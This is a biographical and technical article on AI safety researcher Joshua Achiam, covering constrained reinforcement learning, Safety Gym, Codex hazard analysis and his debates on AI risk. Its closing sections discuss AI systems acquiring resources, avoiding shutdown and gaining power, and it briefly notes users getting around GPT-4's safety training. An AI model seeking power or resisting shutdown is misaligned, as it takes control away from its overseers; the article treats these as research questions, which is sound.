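# Joshua Achiam: from safe reinforcement learning to OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment

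## Education and doctoral work on constrained reinforcement learning, to 2017

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to July 2026. He spent most of those years as a research scientist. In September 2024 he became Head of Mission Alignment, leading a team concerned with the company's adherence to its stated mission, and from February 2026 he held the title of Chief Futurist. His doctoral research, which he began before he joined the company, was about how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage.

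Achiam earned bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida, according to the *About Me* page of his personal site, Just Josh. He completed his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, advised jointly by Pieter Abbeel and Shankar Sastry. In 2017, the year Achiam joined OpenAI, Abbeel listed both Berkeley and OpenAI as his affiliations.

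### Reward, cost and limits

Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Consider a wheeled robot that carries parcels across a warehouse. At each step it is in some state (its position and speed, the whereabouts of shelves and people) and it takes an action, such as a turn of the wheels. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each possible action, so training the robot comes down to adjusting the network's parameters. The designer supplies the reward, perhaps one point for each parcel delivered. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones: a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks the reward once more for every step of delay, and the robot's score is

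r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A robot that earned one point at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Nothing in this arrangement stops the robot from ramming shelves if that gets parcels delivered sooner. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but there is no formula for choosing its size. Even if the designer knows she wants, say, no more than one collision in a thousand trips, she has to guess a penalty, train the robot and check the result. If the penalty is too small, the robot will keep colliding when that speeds up delivery; if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam's dissertation (2021), raises this problem and adds that even a penalty that produces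 a safe policy at the end of training doesn't guarantee that every policy the robot tries during training is safe.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two concerns apart. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the robot's situation: the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state.) The designer adds a separate cost signal, for instance 1 for each step spent in contact with a shelf, together with a limit d. If R(π) stands for the expected total discounted reward of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total discounted cost, the problem becomes

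maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy that does no harm in ninety-nine runs and a great deal in the hundredth can still satisfy it. The framework is older than deep learning, and linear programming finds the exact answer for small problems with known probabilities. But in 2017 researchers lacked a good method for robots with neural-network policies.

### Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

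Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing too much harm during the learning, so a limit on harm that holds only after training is of little use. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which Achiam wrote with David Held, Aviv Tamar and Abbeel, proposed an algorithm, CPO, that aims to respect the limit at every training update.

Suppose the robot has been driving under its current policy, π, and the algorithm is evaluating a new one, π′. Running π′ would show whether it stays within the limit, but the aim is to avoid running policies that exceed it. The algorithm therefore has to predict C(π′) from data the robot gathered under π.

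The prediction rests on the cost advantage of an action: the extra future cost to expect from taking that action in a given state, compared with the usual behaviour of π there. If one could average these advantages over the states that π′ would visit and the actions it would take, dividing by 1 − γ would give the exact difference between C(π′) and C(π). But nobody has data on the states that π′ would visit. Achiam and colleagues use the states visited under π instead, and prove a ceiling on the resulting error:

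C(π′) − C(π) ≤ A/(1 − γ) + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²

A is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the old policy's states. D is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities in those states, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any single state. The last term grows so quickly with γ because a small change in behaviour at each step compounds over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, taking the robot into states it rarely saw before. Reward has a matching lower bound, with the sign of the last term reversed.

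Achiam had proved the reward half of this result on his own in February 2016, in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, a theoretical paper without experiments. Earlier bounds had depended on the largest difference between the policies in any state, which can't be estimated from samples when there are too many states to visit. He used the average difference instead, which can be estimated from samples. The improvement was partial because his bound still includes ε, a maximum over every state. Peter Chen derived an equivalent bound independently at about the same time, and the 2017 paper credits him.

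One could now build an algorithm that pushes up the floor on reward while holding the ceiling on cost under d. Every update would then provably respect the limit. In practice the last term is so steep for γ near 1 that the policy would barely move. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by John Schulman and colleagues, had met the same obstacle in problems with reward alone. Their method, TRPO, replaces the charge for moving with a boundary: the new policy may be anything whose average KL divergence from the old one (another measure of difference between probability distributions) stays within a step size δ. The permitted neighbourhood is the trust region. CPO adds the cost limit to this scheme, and each update looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest average reward advantage for which

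C(π) + A/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

The error term has gone from the cost condition, and the algorithm relies on the trust region to keep the error small.

Solving even this problem exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO solves a simplified version. Close to the current parameters it treats reward and cost as straight slopes, with gradients g and b (the linear approximation), and the KL divergence as a bowl with curvature matrix H (the quadratic approximation). Let x be the change in the parameters, and let c be C(π) − d, the amount by which the present policy exceeds the limit. The update is then to

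maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it. The algorithm looks for the point in the ellipsoid with the highest reward on the permitted side of the plane.

Problems of this shape have a companion problem, the dual, with one unknown for each constraint instead of one for each parameter. With a single cost that leaves two unknowns: λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues give a closed formula for both, and the step follows from them:

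x = (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νb)

The number ν is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight on cost. When the policy is well within the cost limit, ν is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. As the policy nears the limit, ν rises and turns the step away from the direction in which cost increases. CPO differs from older methods mainly in computing ν from scratch at each update. The matrix H is too large to invert, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that only requires multiplying vectors by H.

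Sometimes the present policy has broken the limit by so much that the whole ellipsoid lies on the wrong side of the plane, and no step inside the trust region can satisfy the cost condition. For this case CPO has a recovery step, which leaves reward out of account and lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

The algorithm then runs a line search on every proposed step, ordinary or recovery. Because the slopes and the bowl are approximations, it checks the step against sample estimates of the original conditions and shortens it until they hold. In most of the experiments, it also left an extra margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and applying the limit to the sum.

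### How much the bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a single update can overshoot. Inside the trust region the average difference D is at most √(δ/2), and putting that into the error term gives

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

With a discount of 0.99, a step size of 0.01 and a largest expected cost advantage of 0.1, the numerator is √0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.014, and the denominator is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 140. But if cost is at most 1 per step, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The guarantee therefore rules out nothing in this case, and even a robot that crashed at every step would satisfy it. The paper's experiments used the same step size with a discount of 0.995. At that discount, the same cost advantage gives a permitted excess of about 563, while the maximum possible cost is 200.

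The 0.1 is an assumption, and a smaller ε would help. At a discount of 0.99, the bound rules something out only when ε is below about 0.07. But ε covers every state, including those the robot has never seen, so its value is unknown in a realistic task. Smaller steps would also help, but reducing the excess in the worked example to 10 would mean cutting the step size about 200-fold, and the trust region was meant to avoid tiny steps. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) proved that the reward version of the bound becomes trivial as the discount approaches 1. For tasks scored by average reward per step, they derived a replacement that stays finite and depends on how many steps the system needs, on average, to get from one state to another.

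The proof also assumes an exact solution to the trust region problem, while the working algorithm solves an approximation with noisy samples. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim only "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". When discussing earlier work, they go further and state that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true of the slow update they set aside but not of CPO itself. The theory still supports the algorithm's design by showing that the possible error falls with the square root of the step size, but only experiments can show whether CPO stays near its limits in practice.

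### The robot experiments

The tests used three simulated robots: a point that moves about a plane, a four-legged "ant", and a simple humanoid whose policy takes 102 numbers as input and outputs 10. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that is much narrower than the circle and has no walls. In the Gather task, the robot earns 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. The tests did not include the humanoid in Gather, which left five combinations of robot and task.

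| Robot and task | Steps per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point, Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant, Gather | 500 | 0.2 |

A limit of 0.1 in the point robot's Gather task allows roughly one bomb in ten episodes.

Achiam and colleagues ran TRPO, which maximises reward without limiting cost, to check that the limits mattered, and found that the behaviour that earned the most reward exceeded them. Their main comparison was between CPO and primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method that carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, raising it slightly when cost is above the limit and lowering it slightly when cost is below. Both methods used the same trust region, so the comparison isolated how each sets the weight on cost.

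CPO brought cost close to the limit in all five settings and kept it there, almost exactly at the limit in the two point-robot tasks, without earning less reward than the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its cost swung above and below it during training. This was clearest with the ant on the circle, where cost stayed roughly within bounds until about the 350th iteration, when the ant learned to run and cost rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point robot within its limits but substantially reduced its reward.

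Fixed penalties did worse, as the warehouse example suggests. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have had little basis for choosing between the two weights.

The results support CPO on these tasks, though the comparison was fairly loose. Achiam and colleagues judged the methods by the shape of their learning curves, over five or ten runs each, and did not total the cost each method incurred during training. They tried two learning rates for the rival method's multiplier and reported the better one. In four of the five settings, the plotted cost includes the predicted risk that the algorithm added as a margin. In a separate test of the true cost on the ant tasks, CPO came near the limit without the margin and nearer with it. CPO also needed careful set-up,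 since the more complex robots took unsafe steps with one setting of the method for estimating cost advantages. Achiam later qualified the comparison, after Lagrangian methods kept to their limits more reliably than CPO on Safety Gym, a harder set of tasks that he helped build at OpenAI.

### Surprise, and the pull against safety

CPO relies on the robot finding some reward to learn from. In many tasks, reward arrives only after a long run of correct actions, which random movement almost never produces. Achiam and Sastry (2017) addressed this problem in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work they had first presented at a workshop in 2016. Their robot learns a model of its surroundings alongside its policy. After each action, the algorithm adds a bonus of −η log P to the reward, where P is the probability the model had given to the state that followed and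 η sets the bonus's weight. An outcome to which the model gave a low probability earns a large bonus, which encourages the robot to go where it has not been. A second version of the bonus measures how much the model's prediction has improved over recent updates.

On five simulated control tasks with rare rewards, TRPO without a bonus had a median score of zero throughout. With the surprise bonus it did well on all five, although one of them, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, could also be solved with random bonuses. In the Atari game Freeway, 6 of 10 runs found any reward without the bonus, and all 10 did with it. The strongest existing method, VIME, used a more elaborate model of the environment. Achiam and Sastry's method learned faster than VIME on one task, scored lower on another and matched it on the hardest, and their bonus took about a third as much computing time.

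A known flaw of the surprise bonus is that it attracts the robot to noise once the model is as good as it can be, because the only surprises left are random. Achiam and Sastry expected the robot to find the real reward well before then. By 2021 Achiam had become more sceptical of such bonuses in general. He cited a comparison by other researchers in which a well-tuned algorithm with simple random exploration often beat newer bonus methods on games that had been thought to need them. He expected further gains to come more from better tuning than from new ideas.

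Exploration of this kind is hard to reconcile with safety. A surprise bonus rewards the robot for entering situations that its model predicts badly, where it usually has just as little information about costs. CPO's cost predictions are reliable only close to what the robot has already done, which is why the trust region is necessary. But a robot that never goes further can't learn where the danger is. In the Circle task, it discovers the edge of the strip by crossing it and incurring a cost, and a cost limit above zero leaves some room for this. Achiam studied the surprise bonus and the cost limit in separate papers in 2017 and did not test them together in either.

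## Safety researcher at OpenAI, 2017 to 2024

Achiam came to OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017 and became a full-time employee that December, more than three years before he finished his doctorate. About 50 people worked there when he arrived. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered his testimony at the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, reported that he remembered OpenAI as an extension of a university laboratory, where most of the staff were doctoral students or recent graduates and felt little pressure to publish. He did safety research on a Safe Exploration team with Alex Ray, among others. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, co-authored two of his main papers from these years.

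### Learning skills without a reward

The surprise bonus had dealt with tasks where reward is rare. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), Achiam, Edwards, Amodei and Abbeel removed reward altogether and asked whether a robot could still learn a set of distinct skills, or options.

At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws a random label, say a number from 1 to 8, and gives it to the policy along with the state. A second network, the decoder, then predicts the label from the robot's path. The policy gets a higher reward when the decoder gives the right label a high probability, so each label comes to stand for a recognisable way of moving. The decoder receives the changes in state between 11 evenly spaced moments but not the actions, because the robot could otherwise signal the label with meaningless twitches. Once the decoder assigns the right label a probability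 of about 0.86, the algorithm increases the number of labels, from 8 to 13 and then to 20. With this gradual increase, a single robot could learn hundreds of behaviours.

The method did about as well as two earlier ones on simple robots. On a simulated toddler with 335 inputs, it found no natural crawling or walking, which Achiam and his co-authors took as evidence that how easily behaviors can be told apart is a poor measure of how useful people consider them. In a maze, a simulated ant that started with skills learned this way did no better than one that learned its low-level movements from scratch. Achiam later noted that another group had obtained walking from a related method in 2020. That group's humanoid had episodes that ended when it fell over, so he could not tell whether the algorithm or the set-up had produced the walking.

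### Spinning Up in Deep RL

Achiam was also the main author of *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course that OpenAI published in 2018 for people new to the field. It includes a short introduction to the terms and basic theory, an essay on how to grow into a research role, a reading list arranged by topic, and a code library with short, self-contained versions of six algorithms, including TRPO and its simpler successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Short code is useful because, as Achiam warned in his dissertation, a reported difference between two methods often comes from small, undisclosed differences in tuning.

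The newest of the six algorithms dates from 2018. The library comes in two versions, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow 1, which is now obsolete. Researchers continued to build their own software on the course, including *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

### Safety Gym

By 2019 several algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning existed, but each group tested its own on different tasks and by different rules. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements and introduced Safety Gym, a common set of tests.

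Ray and colleagues also answered an objection from alignment researchers, that designers who cannot write down a correct reward may do no better at writing down a cost, in which case constraints only shift the difficulty from rewards to costs. They replied that developers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjectured, but did not test, that costs would transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

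Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which steers with two independent wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. Each can be assigned to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The obstacles are forbidden patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. The lowest has no constraints, which leaves 18 environments for testing safety. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

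Each step in which the robot does anything unsafe counts as 1 towards a limit. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set the limit at 25 per episode, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

The 2017 comparison relied on learning curves. Ray and colleagues added the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They conceded that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

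To average results over tasks of different difficulty, they divided each score by the score of ordinary PPO, which ignored cost. For violations they compared only the excess over the limit. If PPO ended with an average cost of 75 and another method with 50, that method's violation score would be (50 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the final policy met the limit. These were the averages over all 18 environments:

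| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost. With Doggo, its violation score was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's. The two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two-thirds of the reward, and with Doggo they earned almost no reward. Under the paper's ranking rule, any agent that stays within the cost limit is better than any agent that exceeds it, so the simpler Lagrangian methods ranked above CPO.

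Ray and colleagues wrote that this contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors, and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the ones Achiam had first tested it on. This explanation fits the algorithm's design, but they did not measure the errors directly. They also left out the learned risk estimate used in most of the 2017 experiments, which may explain part of the shortfall. Each result comes from three runs per environment, with settings the team tuned by hand.

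OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), raised the prospect of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The paper gave less reason to expect this from the algorithms it tested, which learn only from fresh experience and so have to keep encountering danger to learn about it.

### Damping the multiplier

Under the Lagrangian methods, cost still swung above and below the limit during training, as it had in 2017. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the rule for updating the multiplier λ. If C is the measured cost, d the limit and k a learning rate, the ordinary rule is

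λ ← max(0, λ + k(C − d)).

The multiplier is therefore a running total of past excesses, an approach control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then drives cost well below the limit, the multiplier slowly falls, and cost climbs again.

Stooke and colleagues replaced this with the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

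λ = max(0, k₁S + k₂E + k₃R)

S is the running total, which cannot fall below zero. E is the present excess, C − d. R is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost has fallen. Suppose the limit is 25, cost starts at 25, and the weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. For one invented sequence of costs, the multiplier would be:

| Update | Cost | Integral term only | With proportional term | With all three terms |
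|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the integral term alone, the penalty is heavier at the fourth update, when cost is back at the limit, than at the second, when cost is at its worst. The proportional term makes the penalty peak along with the cost and ease off as the cost falls. The derivative term adds weight while cost is still rising. (In real training the costs would also change, because a different multiplier produces a different policy.)

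The mathematics resembles that of a weight on a spring. In an idealised version of the problem, with x for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost, the ordinary rule gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and the matrix A acts as friction. A proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix can never be negative, so it can only increase the friction, and it acts in the direction in which cost changes. Stooke and colleagues left a fuller analysis, including how to choose the weights, to later work.

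In experiments, the ordinary multiplier produced swings or overshoots that settled slowly in most Safety Gym environments. In all four environments the team studied closely, adding the proportional term damped them over a wide range of learning rates. Raising the ordinary multiplier's learning rate far enough also stopped the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

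The paper describes these results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym. The improvement over the ordinary multiplier is convincing because both methods ran under the same conditions. The comparison with the 2019 scores is less direct. Three of the four environments had limits of 50 or 200 instead of 25, and a limit of 200 allows a robot to be unsafe for a fifth of its steps. The policy network also now had a memory.

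### Later use and criticism

Within a few years, other researchers were treating CPO and the Safety Gym code as older work to improve on. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for self-driving research, criticised the 2019 code for offering only older algorithms, having parts that were hard to separate and relying on obsolete TensorFlow. It also objected that CPO and similar methods need tens of millions of steps because they learn only from data gathered under the current policy. *GUARD* took Safety Gym as one of its starting points and extended it. OpenAI's repository is now archived, according to the *safety-gym* entry in SourcePulse, an index of open-source software.

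Researchers adopted the cost rate less widely than the tasks. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies still compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, and returns to the 2019 proposal to count cost over all of training.

### The dissertation and the turn to hazard analysis

Achiam's spring 2021 dissertation combines five pieces of work. The part on exploration covers the surprise bonus and option discovery, and the part on safety covers CPO, Safety Gym and the PID method. He presents the safety work in chronological order. His own algorithm, CPO, succeeds at first but fails on harder tasks, and the PID method follows as an attempt to combine CPO's quick reactions with the reliability of Lagrangian methods.

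In the closing chapter, Achiam argued that most AI safety researchers did not know how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers manage risk. Those engineers define the losses they want to prevent, look for hazards (conditions likely to lead to a loss) and set requirements early in a system's life. They treat safety as a property of the whole system. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort by reinventing such methods. He also criticized his own benchmark, Safety Gym, which can show whether a learning algorithm works but not whether a product is safe to release. He wrote that even the best constrained algorithm would not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice without correct medical data and tests. A footnote credits GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as co-author of the final paragraph.

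By then OpenAI was building a product, Codex, on which to try the engineers' approach. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which Achiam, Ray and Amodei wrote with many others, introduced Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub. Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper judged that Codex did not make malware materially easier to develop, and recommended that qualified people review the code it generated before running it.

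Achiam's part in the safety work is clearer in a companion paper, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). It describes the method OpenAI had used to assess Codex, and some of its findings had already appeared in the 2021 paper. Heidy Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin were the primary authors, and Achiam was third of the five authors.

The method starts by testing what the model can do. Engineers assessing a valve or an aircraft already know roughly how it works and fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every test that required several processes to run safely at once, and it could not design a program spread over many modules.

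The assessors then list hazards from six sources, among them the model's applications, its alignment, its legal position and its economic effects. They rate each hazard for severity, using categories that they extended beyond death and injury to cover harms such as radicalisation and discrimination. They also rate its probability, by judgement, since there was little data. The two ratings together determine what happens next:

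| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

In one worked example, a programmer's code already contains a bug, Codex completes it with more bugs, and the finished software exposes its users' private data. The assessors rate this hazard 2B, which means operations must stop until someone fixes the problem. They then propose controls, such as software that scans code for security flaws, and lower the rating to 2C, a level of risk that senior managers may accept or reject. Finally, they propose human evaluation and deliberate attempts to make the model fail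 as ways to check that the controls work.

In another example, Codex helps someone build a weapons system. This is rated 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, because the model could not yet write such software. That could change as models improve, so the framework calls for continuous testing. The scoring can also be loose. After controls such as rate limits, the rating becomes 3E, which lowers the severity but not the probability, although rate limits would seem to make a weapon harder to build and no less deadly.

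### GPT-4 and "Achiam et al."

Achiam had a small part in his most cited work, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The requested citation is "OpenAI (2023)", but the report lists its several hundred authors alphabetically, and his name comes first. Reference lists, such as the one in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024), reproduce that order, and citation styles that give only the first name shorten it to "Achiam et al." The report credits him as one of 26 contributors to model safety. It lists Jakub Pachocki as overall lead on pretraining and John Schulman, the first author of TRPO, as overall lead on reinforcement learning and alignment.

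The safety training that the report describes used reinforcement learning without a separate limit on harmful behavior. GPT-4 followed a written rubric to classify the answers of the model being trained, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content, and the reward depended partly on that classification. The model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since earlier versions had refused even to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, though users could still find ways around its training. Because the safety signal was part of the reward, the team had to decide how much weight to give it, a choice that Achiam's constrained methods were meant to spare designers.

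## Head of Mission Alignment, September 2024 to February 2026

On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named Achiam Head of Mission Alignment in a note to staff that dealt mainly with departures. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had said earlier that day that she was leaving. Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff announcing another 2 big exits* (2024) reported that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, would leave too. Altman said the three had decided independently, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (2024).

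Altman said Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" so that it could succeed at its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work.

Outsiders were already watching how OpenAI staffed its safety work. In May 2024 the company had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research.

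### Mission alignment and technical alignment

In AI research, alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. One example is the reinforcement learning that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. Achiam's new role concerned the company's conduct, and other people ran the research on its models.

Achiam's job title caused confusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, at first mistook Achiam for OpenAI's head of alignment and wrote that he was on record denying the risk from misaligned AI. A week later, Mowshowitz (2024) apologised for both errors in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. The confusion continued after his correction. When the team closed, Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, described its purpose in terms of the company's AI models, and Çıtak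 (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, treated it as one of OpenAI's safety functions.

The team's work is thinly documented. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left a month after Achiam's appointment, and the company split up his team. Brundage (2024) wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that some of its projects would move to the Mission Alignment team, which Achiam was still building, but he did not say which ones. Brundage had advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI, and he thought neither was ready.

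Achiam gave the fullest account of the job just after leaving it, in a talk that OpenAI published as *Event Replay* (2026). He had concentrated on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss. In an earlier recording, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the host said that Achiam's team had been working with philanthropists, had recently brought together a group of university faculty, and led much of the company's work with the OpenAI Forum, its community of outside experts. Achiam's official biography for both events described the role as "defining and evangelizing the mission".

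All of this is research, outreach and persuasion. It is not public whether the team could delay or stop a product, or whether its advice ever changed a decision. At the 2025 event, Achiam said that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the final say on what OpenAI released and on its safety standards.

### How likely, and how soon

To correct his first reading, Mowshowitz collected Achiam's public posts from 2021 to 2024, and Achiam checked a draft for major errors. The posts show that Achiam does think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. In 2021 he counted himself among the people worried about such risks, and in April 2023 he wrote that they were real, even if unlikely, and that AGI made several of them more likely. By March 2024 he thought public discussion had become too complacent. In the same post, he called "total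 doomerism" baseless and unconcerned optimism indefensible.

Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at about one in a million, and the chance within a hundred years at "much less than 100%". He also thought most discussion neglected gradual transformations of humanity, and AGI could, in his view, contribute to a disaster without intending one. For instance, people might ask a helpful, well-aligned system to solve a scientific problem, and the solution might let them build a superweapon.

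Mowshowitz objected that nobody could be sure enough of their own picture of AI to justify one in a million. Simple arithmetic supports his objection. If Achiam allowed a one in a thousand chance that his picture was badly wrong, and the risk in that case was one in a hundred, this possibility alone would contribute one in 100,000, ten times his total. Mowshowitz conceded that the claim was narrower than it looked, because it covered only everyone being physically dead within the decade, and left open the chance that the world would by then be on an irreversible path to extinction. The hundred-year figure was loose enough to include Mowshowitz's own estimate.

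Achiam was harsher about other people's estimates, writing that anyone who put the chance that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" at 5–10% or more was not thinking clearly. The words "immediately" and "intentionally" exclude accidents, misuse and slow loss of control, which make up much of what worries people who give high estimates. Mowshowitz thought it mattered little whether an AI acted intentionally. But even for the narrow scenario, the posts Mowshowitz collected contain no calculation that would rule out 5%. Achiam doubted a sudden catastrophe mainly because he thought physics largely ruled out a "hard take off", in which AI very quickly improves itself to overwhelming ability.

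In November 2022 he also wrote that the timelines he was hearing were far out of touch with reality. Mowshowitz pointed out that many people at OpenAI, including Altman, now held such timelines. Achiam later moved toward them himself. In October 2025 he spoke of AGI within a few years, and in February 2026 he said that by most subjective measures AI was already close to what people would once have called AGI.

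### Goals, power and values

Many arguments for a high risk of extinction depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed. In March 2023 Achiam argued that nobody had shown this. He noted that for every goal of the form "make X true", there is a longer one, "make X true by means of these particular actions", and an AI with the second kind of goal has no use for extra resources unless the listed actions include getting them. If goals that lead to power-seeking are vanishingly rare among all possible goals, a slightly misaligned AI will almost surely not have one. He concluded that we don't know whether they are that rare, and that researchers had turned an open question into an article of faith.

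Mowshowitz accepted the logic but thought it absurd to suppose power-seeking would be rare among the goals people would actually give an AI. He observed that most large human projects involve pursuing money, influence or time along the way. His objection is strong, because the goals that training produces matter more than the share of conceivable goals that lead to power-seeking. People mostly want an AI for tasks where they can't list the actions in advance, which favours goals about outcomes. But the objection doesn't refute Achiam's demand for evidence, and Mowshowitz agreed that researchers should keep testing.

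They were closer on how AI would come by its power. In April 2023 Achiam wrote that safety researchers worried too much about AI seizing resources, when the market was eager to hand them over:

- Companies were already choosing systems that could make complex decisions with little human oversight, so any plan that relied on keeping AI away from power was "dead on arrival".
- Developers should therefore work out, field by field, what safe behaviour means: how an AI handling money avoids huge losses, for example, or how much computing power it may buy for its own retraining.
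- They should then turn those limits into training objectives.

This is recognisably the approach he took in his earlier research on cost limits. Mowshowitz replied that customers want general agents for vaguely defined tasks, where such limits are hardest to write.

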